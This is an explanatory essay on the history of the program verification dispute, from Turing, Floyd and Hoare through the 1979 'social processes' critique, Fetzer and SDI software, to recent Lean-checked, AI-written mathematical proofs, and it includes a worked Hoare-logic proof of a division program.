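# Can a Program Be Proved Correct? The Program Verification Dispute and Its Meaning for Provable AI Safety

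## What a proof of program correctness is, and how the dispute began

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Computer scientists developed it, mostly from the late 1960s, as an alternative to testing, which checks a program only on the cases someone thinks to try. From 1979, critics disputed what such a proof establishes. Some doubted that anyone could have good reason to believe a proof too long and dull to read. Others accepted the proofs but denied that they could guarantee how a running machine would behave. The argument continued through the 1980s and has returned with proposals to build artificial intelligence systems that come with proofs of safety.

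### Programs, specifications and models

A program is a set of instructions for a computer. The word can mean the text a programmer writes, the abstract procedure the text describes, or the process that occurs in a machine when the program runs. Here it means the text.

A specification describes the result a program should produce, while the program gives the steps for producing it. Brian Cantwell Smith, one of the critics, explained the difference using a milk delivery route in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The specification might ask for one delivery at each store by the shortest total route. The program would have to give the directions, such as four blocks north, then right, then a stop at the grocery on the corner. A driver could not make the deliveries from the specification alone, or tell from the directions alone that the route was the shortest.

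Both documents depend on a model, a simplified description of the part of the world they deal with. In another of Smith's examples, a program that sets drug doses might represent a patient's rate of absorption as a number proportional to body weight. The model omits irrelevant facts, such as the patient's taste in music, but it may also omit medically relevant ones. This problem hardly arises in pure arithmetic, because the numbers are themselves the subject matter. Arithmetic therefore provides the easiest examples of a proof of correctness, which is a deduction that every run of a program, as defined by its programming language, satisfies the program's specification.

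### A proof in full

The standard notation goes back to the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In its modern form a Hoare triple looks like this:

{P} S {Q}

S is a program. P, the precondition, and Q, the postcondition, are assertions about the values of its variables. The triple means that if P is true when S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. Hoare put the braces around the program. Later writers moved them to the assertions to insert more assertions between the lines of a program, as Apt and Olderog explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019).

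Hoare's own example divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using nothing but subtraction. It takes y away from x again and again, counts the subtractions in q, and keeps what is left in r:

```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;
    q := q + 1
```

The sign := means that the computer works out the value on the right and stores it under the name on the left. The two indented lines form a loop, which the computer repeats as long as y is no larger than r. With x = 17 and y = 5, the program runs as follows.

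| | q | r | q·5 + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| After one pass | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| After two passes | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| After three passes | 3 | 2 | 17 |

Now 5 is larger than 2, so the loop stops, with quotient 3 and remainder 2. This is a test, and the program passes it. The run is no evidence about 18 and 5 unless one understands why it worked. A proof has to establish the general triple, for whole numbers x and y:

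{x ≥ 0 and y > 0} program {x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y}

The last column of the table contains the idea of the proof. Both q and r change on every pass, yet q·y + r always comes to x. An assertion that each pass of a loop leaves true is a loop invariant, and the one needed here is

x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0.

Hoare's rule for assignments makes it possible to check this mechanically by working backwards from the desired result. For an assertion to be true after the assignment v := e, the same assertion with e in place of v must be true before it. For example, r − y ≥ 0 must hold before r := r − y if r ≥ 0 is to hold after it.

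The two lines before the loop, r := x and then q := 0, must make the invariant true. For it to hold after q := 0, x = 0·y + r and r ≥ 0 must hold before that line. For those to hold after r := x, x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0 must hold before it. The equation is true for any numbers, and the precondition guarantees x ≥ 0, so the invariant holds when the loop begins.

Next, suppose that the invariant holds at the start of some pass. The computer makes the pass only if y ≤ r, so that is known too. For the invariant to hold at the end, after q := q + 1, we need x = (q + 1)·y + r and r ≥ 0 just before that line. Back over r := r − y, the requirement becomes

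x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0.

The right-hand side of the equation expands to q·y + y + r − y, which simplifies to q·y + r, and this equals x by the invariant. The inequality is equivalent to y ≤ r. One pass therefore preserves the invariant, and so does any number of passes.

When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and y ≤ r is false, so r < y. Together, these give x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which satisfies the postcondition.

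The triple guarantees a result only if the program finishes, as Hoare acknowledged. His twelve-line proof has no precondition, so it covers even division by zero, where the loop subtracts 0 for ever and never produces a result. A separate argument shows that the program finishes if the divisor y is at least 1. In that case, r drops by at least 1 on each pass and never goes below 0, so the loop ends after at most x passes. *Euclidean division*, by Jean-Christophe Filliâtre, gives a version of the proof for the verification tool Why3 that adds the requirement that the divisor be positive and specifies r as the quantity that must keep falling.

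### What the proof covers and what it takes for granted

The proof takes half a page and shows that the result holds for every permitted pair of numbers. To get the same assurance for 32-bit numbers, a tester would have to try about 18 billion billion pairs, which would take nearly six centuries at a billion pairs a second.

The proof assumes that each instruction behaves as the language definition specifies. Addition is a good example, because a computer, unlike a mathematician, has a largest number, and its designers must decide what happens when a sum exceeds it. Hoare described three choices, using a toy machine whose largest number is 3. Adding 1 to 3 may give no result, so that the program never completes the operation; it may give 3; or it may wrap round to 0. He chose nine axioms of arithmetic that hold under all three choices, and the division proof uses no others, so it is valid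 for any of these designs. A proof that relied on x + 1 being larger than x would not be valid for all of them. Hoare warned that a program's proved properties need not hold on a machine that breaks the axioms chosen.

The same goes for the compiler, which translates the program's text into machine instructions, and for the circuits that execute them. In *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, Jan Tušil points out that engineers consider a processor broken if it does not follow its manual. This places the fault with the processor, but a broken processor can still print a wrong quotient even when the program's proof is valid.

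### From Turing to the letters of 1989

Xavier Leroy, in his lecture *How can we reason about software?* (2021), traces the subject to three articles, by Turing, Floyd and Hoare. The critics came later, and much of the dispute took place in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It printed Hoare's article, the 1979 attack, Fetzer's article and the letters responding to it.

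- 1949. On 24 June Alan Turing presented *Checking a large routine* at the conference in Cambridge that inaugurated the EDSAC computer. He proposed that the programmer attach "definite assertions" to a program which a checker could test one by one, and name a quantity that decreases until the machine stops. His example computed factorials by repeated addition. The printed version had several transcription errors, and a corrected one appeared only in 1984.
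- 1967. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd published the first fully formal method, for programs drawn as flowcharts. Every loop had to contain a point with an assertion that held whenever the computation reached it. Apt and Olderog note that Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis.
- 1969. Hoare replaced the flowcharts with rules that apply directly to a program's text.
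- 1979. Perlis reappeared on the other side. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through discussion and use, and that proofs of programs get neither.
- 1985. Smith argued that a proof compares a program with a specification and leaves out the relation of both to the world.
- 1988. The philosopher James Fetzer published "Program Verification: The Very Idea" in the September issue of *Communications*. He held that no mathematical proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do.
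- 1989. Replies filled the correspondence pages. The bibliography by William Rapaport, *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), lists a protest with ten signatories and five further letters in March alone, then more in April and July, with answers from Fetzer.

### Missile defence and ten million lines of code

Money and weapons gave the question its urgency. By 1985, according to Smith, the US Defense Department had spent "many millions of dollars" on program verification over ten years. Industry was interested too: General Electric hoped to prove the programs in its washing machines free of bugs, since one serious bug could destroy the profit on a model. (The US Army Research Office also paid for part of the work behind the 1979 attack.)

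In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Its managers hoped to spend $33 billion on research and testing over six years, as Charles Mohr reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Computers would have to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons, judge which shots had hit and aim again, in an attack that might last only thirty minutes.

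Smith wrote that the software was estimated at ten million lines or more, while proofs at that time covered programs of a few hundred lines. The government's own Fletcher study concluded that the battle-management software would be harder to produce than any software yet built, civil or military, as quoted in *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress. By comparison, the combat software of the Navy's AEGIS ships had about two million instructions.

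Besides being large, the software could not be made dependable in the usual way, by running it in actual use, finding the faults and repairing them. Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, and there would be no time for repairs during a real one. A proof of correctness, if anyone could produce one, looked like one of the few kinds of assurance available before an attack.

David Parnas thought it would not help. He was a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs and no objection to defence work as such, and he sat on the panel advising the Initiative on battle-management computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985, the opening day of the Budapest congress that heard Smith's paper. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Their main argument was that the software depended on facts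 about enemy weapons that nobody would know before the battle, and that nobody could ever have confidence in it without realistic testing.

One of Parnas's essays dealt with verification. The proofs he had seen were of programs well under 500 lines long, for easily defined mathematical tasks. A missile defence would also have to keep working after part of its equipment was destroyed. In twenty years he had found only one attempt to prove that a program would get the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on assumptions he considered extremely unrealistic. Worst of all, there was no specification to prove the software against, and any that people wrote might be wrong, so he said of a proof for even part of the system, "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it."

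Commander James Offutt, who was in charge of battle management for the Initiative, conceded to Mohr that current programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough. He said the research was meant to find better ones, and that simulation could provide realistic tests. In a letter of 31 July 1985, the computer scientist John McCarthy, whose papers of the early 1960s had helped to found the study of program proofs, accused the scientists who called reliable software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence" to support a political cause. In his notes from the same week, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he insisted that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified.

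McCarthy was right that nobody had shown any such law. Better tools might in time extend proofs from a few hundred lines to ten million, but they would not supply the missing specification. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had Parnas on its advisory panel, defined correctness separately from trustworthiness. It called software correct if it satisfied its specification, and measured its trustworthiness by the probability that it contained no error that would make the system fail catastrophically.

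## The case for treating programs as mathematics

McCarthy had argued for program proofs since the early 1960s, long before missile defence made them a political issue. He held that a program is a mathematical object, like a number or an equation, so proof should settle whether it meets its specification. Hoare and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra took much the same view. Much of the later dispute concerned how much certainty they had promised and what that certainty covered.

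### McCarthy's programs as functions

In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a 1962 congress paper, McCarthy compared the science he wanted with Newton's mechanics. One should be able to deduce from a few assumptions about programs that a given procedure solves a given problem, just as one can deduce from Newton's laws that the planets move as Kepler described. McCarthy had complained in *A Basis for a Mathematical Theory of Computation*, first presented in May 1961, that Turing machines and the other existing theories had artificial features that made it hard to prove things about algorithms.

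He proposed to write programs as functions. Here are two of his ways to compute a factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n:

n! = if n = 0 then 1 else n × (n − 1)!

g(n, s) = if n = 0 then s else g(n − 1, n × s)

The function g keeps a running product, s, as it counts down. For example, g(4, 1) = g(3, 4) = g(2, 12) = g(1, 24) = g(0, 24) = 24, which is 4!. To show that this works for every n, McCarthy proved that g(n, s) = n! × s. He used a rule he called recursion induction, under which two functions are the same if they satisfy the same defining equation and the computation it describes always finishes. So he only had to check that n! × s satisfies the equation for g. When n is 0, n! × s is s, as the equation requires. Otherwise n! × s must equal (n − 1)! × (n × s), and it does, because n! = n × (n − 1)!. Setting s to 1 gives g(n, 1) = n!.

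This argument doesn't refer to any machine. McCarthy defined even the computer abstractly, as a finite automaton characterised by the effect that running a program has on its memory and outputs. Some theorists still work this way. *Meanings as programs* (2025) constructs a purely mathematical theory whose objects are programs, instructions and data structures.

McCarthy concluded that it should be possible "almost to eliminate debugging". He used "debugging" to mean trying a program on supposedly typical cases until it seems to work. Instead, the programmer would prove that the program met its specification, and a computer would check the proof. He knew from Gödel's theorem of 1931 that any theory used for such proofs leaves some true statements without proofs, but he expected these to be sweeping statements that programmers could do without.

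Eight years later, McCarthy asked NASA for $33,500 to begin turning the idea into a usable tool. In *Proposal for Research in Mathematical Theory of Computation* (McCarthy, 1970), he looked forward to the day when customers would refuse to buy a program without a proof of its correctness. He argued that a programmer's reasons for expecting each step to work are never deep, so a suitable language should be able to express them formally. He added that a specification is usually shorter and clearer than the program, but admitted that no convenient notation for specifications existed yet.

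McCarthy's tone had hardened by October 1985, a few months after his letter about missile defence. In a short draft, *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (McCarthy, 1985), he called the debugging of programs "a mathematical disgrace" and wrote that trying examples is like verifying a theorem by substituting numbers.

### Why testing cannot replace a proof

In the 1970 proposal, for example, McCarthy imagined a program that adds four whole numbers unless they are a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, in which case it returns 0. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1970 nobody knew whether a counterexample existed, so the program could have passed tests for centuries without anyone learning whether it was correct. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, showed that the program always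 adds correctly.

Ordinary programs handle numbers of limited size, so in principle a tester could try every case. A program like Hoare's division routine, with two 32-bit inputs, has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion a second. A million computers at that speed would finish in about five hours. With a third 32-bit input, they would need 2.5 million years.

Testers therefore try only a sample of the pairs, and their chance of finding a fault depends on how many pairs it affects. If it affects one pair in a thousand, ten thousand random tests have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. If it affects a single pair, a year of testing at a billion pairs a second has a 1 in 585 chance of finding it. Dijkstra famously made the general point that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence.

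Engineers in other fields learn more from each test because the things they build mostly behave continuously. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that gives the right answer for ten may give a wrong one for nine, since a single comparison in its text can send the two cases down different paths. In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science*, Dijkstra called computers a "radical novelty" and complained that people misjudge them by planning for the future with familiar concepts that do not quite fit.

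Dijkstra also argued from the size of programs. If a program has N parts, each right with probability p, and errors in different parts are independent, the whole program is right with probability pᴺ. With a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be right, that comes to only 37%. To raise it to 99%, each part would have to be about 99.999% likely to be right. He concluded that programmers cannot build large programs that work unless they can be extremely confident of every component, and that testing a few cases cannot give them that confidence.

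### Hoare's "exact science"

Hoare opened his 1969 article by calling computer programming "an exact science". His reason was that people can in principle work out everything about a program, including what will happen when it runs "in any given environment", by pure deduction from its text.

The words about the environment are essential, because a program's text does not by itself determine what happens when a sum exceeds max, the machine's largest number. Hoare described three ways of handling such an overflow and wrote each as an extra axiom. For a machine that wraps round, the axiom is max + 1 = 0. Once someone has chosen an axiom, the result follows by deduction. If a program works only under one of these axioms, Hoare required the programmer to state it among the preconditions for using the program. He saw a practical advantage in attempting such proofs, because many supposedly portable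 programs relied by accident on some quirk of one machine. An attempt to prove one of them correct from the general axioms would fail, exposing the problem before anyone moved the program to another machine.

Hoare also required that the user's intentions be expressible as assertions about the values of variables, and that the compiler and the machine obey the axioms. He thought it might also be possible to prove that they did, starting from axioms about the logical properties of the circuits. If the program, the compiler and the hardware had been proved correct, people could predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". For the time being, he expected proofs to be difficult even for very able programmers, and perhaps feasible only for simple designs.

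Hoare went further in his inaugural lecture at Oxford on 17 October 1985, *The mathematics of programming* (Hoare, 1986). He held that computers are mathematical machines, programs are mathematical expressions and a programming language is a mathematical theory. He said programmers could derive programs from specifications by laws "as simple and elegant as those of elementary arithmetic". But in the version that the magazine *Byte* printed in August 1986, he then wrote that these were "general philosophical and moral principles, but all the actual evidence is against them". Computers, programs, programming languages and even programmers were not as he had described them. He was setting out what programming should become, and he knew that practice was still far from it.

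### Dudley's letter

Readers of the later dispute often met these statements in shortened form. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the quarrel over Fetzer's article in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in September 1989. He quoted Hoare's 1969 sentence without the words "in any given environment" and without an ellipsis to mark the omission.

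Richard Dudley, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in a letter that the *Notices* printed in February 1990. He pointed out that the environment includes the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, so the missing words were important to the meaning. He added that neither Barwise nor Fetzer had told readers about Hoare's "However". Dudley thought that Hoare was discussing what would work best for programmers in the future, and that the incomplete quotations had done readers a disservice.

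Barwise admitted that he had copied the sentence from Fetzer's article without checking the original. Fetzer told him that earlier drafts had contained an ellipsis, which had somehow disappeared. But Barwise did not think that restoring the missing words settled the dispute, because "environment" could mean two things. It could mean the physical surroundings of a real computer, in which case no proof could cover all the consequences of running a program there. It could also mean a mathematical description of those surroundings, in which case a proof is possible and is useful to the extent that the description is accurate.

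Hoare's article favours the mathematical meaning. He describes a program's environment with axioms, such as max + 1 = 0, and a programmer can only assume that a particular machine obeys them. He left the failure of physical components out of the proof, treating it as a matter of "the reliability of the electronics".

### How much certainty they promised

None of these writers promises certainty about a physical machine. McCarthy told NASA in 1970 that verifying a program may require knowledge of the world outside the computer. Dudley wrote that essentially everyone agreed a strict mathematical proof could not show that a physical computer will execute a program correctly. He compared program verification to predicting a satellite's orbit, which astronomers do very accurately without claiming to prove where the satellite will be. Tušil defends Hoare's sentence on the ground that a processor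 that departs from its manual is broken, but applies this only when the processor runs within the voltage, temperature and clock speed it was designed for.

They did overstate the case in other ways. Hoare's "limited only by" left out at least two other sources of failure. The specification may be wrong, and the axioms may misdescribe the circuits. Hoare later acknowledged the first problem, writing in *Retrospective* (2009) that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". McCarthy claimed in the 1970 proposal that all the desired properties of most programs are mathematical. That is reasonable for a division routine, but much less so for a program that has to tell warheads from decoys.

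Their forecasts for the industry were also wrong. Customers went on paying for unproved programs, and programmers went on debugging them.

### Reliable without proof

By the 1990s much of that unproved software worked well. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect errors to severely limit the size of programs. Professionally written software was thought to reach customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. He wrote that part of the research on correctness had rested on "the ideal of certainty achieved by mathematical proof". Yet telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had found that, of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software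 errors, mostly in a couple of cases where radiation doses for cancer patients were miscalculated.

Hoare credited ordinary engineering practice for much of this. Design reviews caught mistakes early. Programmers also wrote redundant checks. In one kind of system, programs that found and reset implausible records lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. Strict testing also improved the people and methods behind the code, because a failed test showed managers that the process needed attention.

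He also had an explanation for why debugging works so much better than the number of untested cases suggests. People use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways that exercise only a tiny proportion of the possible paths through the code. He compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. Once programmers have swatted the first kind, users can live with a large swarm of the second. If each remaining error will cause trouble only once in 5,000 years, and users still report a hundred new ones a year, the program must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors. Even if programmers corrected every reported error, they would need a thousand years to remove a fifth of the total.

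This is a serious answer to McCarthy and Dijkstra, since a tester who covers the cases people use may not need to test the rest of the 2⁶⁴. The answer is weaker when someone is looking for the rare cases. In 2009 Hoare observed that attackers exploit faults that "no reasonable test strategy could ever remove", and that this had done more than any fatal accident to interest industry in verification. By then he considered it his "basic mistake" to have treated proof and testing as rivals, since both add to the evidence that a program is correct.

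In the 1996 paper, Hoare gave theory a large but indirect share of the credit. Programmers had largely abandoned instructions that jump to arbitrary points in a program. Proof rules explain why that helped, because programs without jumps need only straightforward proofs. IBM's senior managers accepted the change after a theorem showed that any program could, in principle, be replaced by one without jumps. Hoare now recommended a narrower role for proof, with researchers finding the most critical parts of a large system, such as the code that coordinates processes running at the same time. An error there can escape testing for years and then cause a failure costing many millions.

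## The 1979 objection that program proofs lack readers

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would not make anyone trust software more, even if their logic was sound. They held that a proof persuades mathematicians only after other mathematicians have read it and used it, and that nobody would do this for the proof of a program.

### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

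De Millo and colleagues gave examples of proofs that turned out to be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Hardy and Littlewood presented their first joint paper to the London Mathematical Society in June 1911, then found that the proof was wrong and never published it. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, reached contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced a new proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

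They concluded that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct the errors in mathematics. Someone with a new proof first explains it to colleagues and, if they find it believable, writes it up for referees and a journal. Readers who like the proof restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own proofs, which gives them more chances to find any mistake. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Few theorems get so much attention. Stanislaw Ulam had estimated that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and most of them have almost no readers.

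Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, replied that he did not believe a general election should decide whether a theorem is correct. His letter was one of eleven that *Communications* printed in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Lamport was right that votes don't determine whether a theorem is true, but the 1979 argument concerned how people become confident that a theorem follows from its axioms. Kempe's proof challenges that argument more than Lamport's objection does, because it was published and read, yet its readers missed the flaw for eleven years.

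### Proofs that nobody wants to read

De Millo and colleagues then imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof. They described such proofs as long but shallow chains of substitutions that simple algebra can check. They argued that nobody would sketch one on a napkin or stop a colleague in the hall to explain it. Because nobody would read the proof, nobody would restate or reuse it, and a programmer could only accept it on faith or reject it. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

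Dijkstra had already answered an earlier version of the paper, presented at a conference in January 1977. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* he mocked the idea that each line of a program needs 66 lines of proof, the same ratio as in the 1979 scenario. He asked how the authors knew that nobody communicated such proofs. In his view, they had described proofs too long and ugly to communicate and ignored the researchers who were exchanging better ones. He also accused them of confusing the love of perfection with the claim to have achieved it.

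W. D. Maurer, of George Washington University, gave an example in his letter of November 1979. A colleague could not prove that a certain sorting program always finishes. The program works at a position I in a list of 100 numbers. If the number there is no larger than the next one, the program moves forward. Otherwise it swaps the two and moves back. The proof needs a quantity that changes steadily, but I both rises and falls. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting U, the number of pairs in the list, adjacent or not, that are in the wrong order. Each swap lowers U by 1, so the quantity 2U − I + 99 falls on every pass. It falls by 1 when the program moves forward without a swap, and by 2 − 1 = 1 when the program swaps and moves back. At the start of the list, where the program cannot move back, it swaps and moves forward, and the quantity falls by 3. Maurer was excited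 and drove back to tell his colleague.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Maurer's example supported their point. He could mull over his program because it was eleven lines long, compact and interesting, and they had never denied that people read proofs about algorithms. They doubted that he would feel the same about a report writer in a company's accounting package. That seems right, but it makes the objection much narrower. If proofs of short programs can have readers, the objection depends on whether those proofs can be combined into a proof of a large program.

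### Large programs and changing specifications

Supporters of verification argued that a large system consists of many small algorithms, so its proof would be the sum of many small, readable proofs. De Millo and colleagues called this the scaling-up argument and considered it the only attractive defence of verification. They rejected it because real systems are full of patches and special cases. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system handles user interfaces and error messages. Since changing a single line can break a program, they also saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over from one version to the next.

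Dijkstra had treated a similar sensitivity to small changes as a reason to prefer proof to testing. Maurer replied to De Millo and colleagues that a careful change leaves most of a proof intact, because every subroutine the programmer has not touched still satisfies its own precondition and postcondition. A main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, though some ways of passing data between subroutines can complicate this. This is a good answer to the claim about changing one line, but it doesn't make the proofs any more interesting to read.

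Specifications were a harder problem. A specification for the French National Railroad's payroll would have to cover more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, and "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" says that they change daily or even hourly. A formal specification also starts from someone's informal idea of what the program should do, and no formal proof can show that the specification matches that idea.

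*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* also argues that checking a program against a specification has value only if people derived the two independently, but in practice they keep adjusting each to fit the other. This argument is weaker, because the two may still disagree after many adjustments, and an attempted proof can reveal the disagreement. An essay published on Ivan Gavran's website in August 2026 reaches a similar conclusion, according to Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*. When the program and specification conflict, people decide which to change.

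Most of the November letters praised the paper, and several focused on specifications. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, could not recall a case where a proof would have been useful. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and enhancing programs. Only 17% of that time, or about 8% of the total, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while far more went on improvements that users requested. Maurer agreed that wrong specifications usually cause more bugs than wrong programs. For example, a verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification did not rule that out.

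*I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (Gasarch, 2021) recounts how Hoare once demonstrated the problem. He proved that a program sorted correctly, then pointed out that a program printing only zeros would also have met the specification. The specification required the output to be in order but not to contain the same numbers as the input.

### A checker in place of the reader

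De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a fully automatic verifier to make up for the shortage of readers. Even if one printed "VERIFIED", they argued, the programmer would know that the program met its specification, but not how dependable it was or what would happen beyond its limits. Worse, the programmer might remove safeguards, a danger they called the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any.

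Maurer replied that the limits are stated in the precondition, and that programmers already trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce. He hoped that people would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Harvey Abramson, of the University of British Columbia, asked who would verify the verifier. He saw no reason to believe a verifier that examined itself and reported success.

A computer can check a proof far more easily than it can find one. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" cites Albert Meyer's result that a computer able to decide formulas of up to a thousand bits, even in a simple theory, would have to fill the observable universe. A proof checker receives a finished proof and only tests whether each step follows the rules. Abramson's regress remains, but it leads back to a single program that many people can inspect and use. Trust in the checker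 then grows much as trust in a theorem does, and it extends to every proof the checker accepts.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan made a similar argument in 2009. They accepted that people develop both proofs and programs socially, but saw no conflict with formal verification, which they thought should make collaboration easier. Later work in mathematics supports their view. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes several projects in which volunteer teams filled in the details of a formal proof (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026). They used Lean, a language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 for proving code correct.

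### The authors' later defence

At a public discussion in June 2021, De Millo and Lipton still stood by the paper. Gasarch reported in a post that the paper had reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from studying it. A computer science professor at Illinois commented on the post, calling the paper a "hit piece" and saying that many people had lost their jobs because of it. Gasarch conceded that the paper's prediction might have been self-fulfilling. If so, the scarcity of large verified systems in the following decades is weak evidence that the paper was right. Donaldson (2010) noted that Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of *Communications*, had judged the paper misguided.

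In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) put more weight on explanation, writing that a mathematical proof has to show why something is true as well as that it is true. He compared two results about packing equal spheres as densely as possible. Reviewers were reportedly only 99% sure of Thomas Hales's proof for three dimensions, so Hales also produced a formal proof. Maryna Viazovska's proof for eight dimensions needed no such check. Experts understood it within days, and within a week she and four colleagues were adapting it to twenty-four dimensions.

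A proof like Viazovska's is plainly better to have, but Hales's case counts against the 1979 claim, because a formal proof too long for anyone to read raised mathematicians' confidence in his theorem. When Lipton restated the argument in *Discussion About Proving—Again* (2022), he based it on complexity instead, writing that the correctness of a real system is "terribly complex" and that the proof methods of mathematics do not suit huge, complex statements.

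### Proofs written by AI

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, called this "industrial pollution" and applied their 1979 argument to it. They feared that so many unreadable proofs would exhaust mathematicians' limited attention before anyone could separate the valuable results from the rest.

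A result announced later that month is a good test. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time. OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of roughly n·(log log n)/√(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound.

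Readers appeared at once. Fortnow's 28 October post on Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), already lists a separate paper from Anthropic and simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. By then Bernardo Subercaseaux had derived a further result about Turing machines. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof. Mazor and Pass had used ChatGPT extensively but wrote that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

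People were simplifying and reusing the proof, much as the 1979 paper says mathematicians do. But others believed the result before that work was finished. Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Lean alone can't explain his confidence, because other people's proofs were already available. The harder cases are machine-checked results that nobody has bothered to rewrite.

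Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes such results, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself that they are true. The same could be said of much belief in ordinary mathematics. Fortnow says in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs by human authors, and trusted the authors and their other readers. Anyone who cannot follow a proof must trust somebody or something, and a checker at least examines every step.

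Fortnow also recalls spending many hours as a graduate student confirming each step of a difficult manuscript. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he "had nothing". A checker can't supply that intuition either. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and make intelligibility to humans part of the definition of a proof. The lack of intuition is a serious complaint for mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem holds. It matters much less for a payroll program, because a proof can help assure users that they will get the right pay even if it gives nobody any insight.

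Faster proofs also weaken the argument that verification costs too much. In 1979 Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. Cook's estimate is rough because it assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as much work as a page of a textbook. Even if it is ten times too high, redoing a proof after every change to a program looks far less absurd than it did in 1979.

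Tedious detail is also less of an obstacle now. De Millo and colleagues had called it "a silly waste of resources" to insist on the formal steps that mathematicians skip. In the Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explained that some of OpenAI's papers had no Lean proofs because even obvious facts about the running time of algorithms were hard to formalise. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of the results he had in mind, and he added that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

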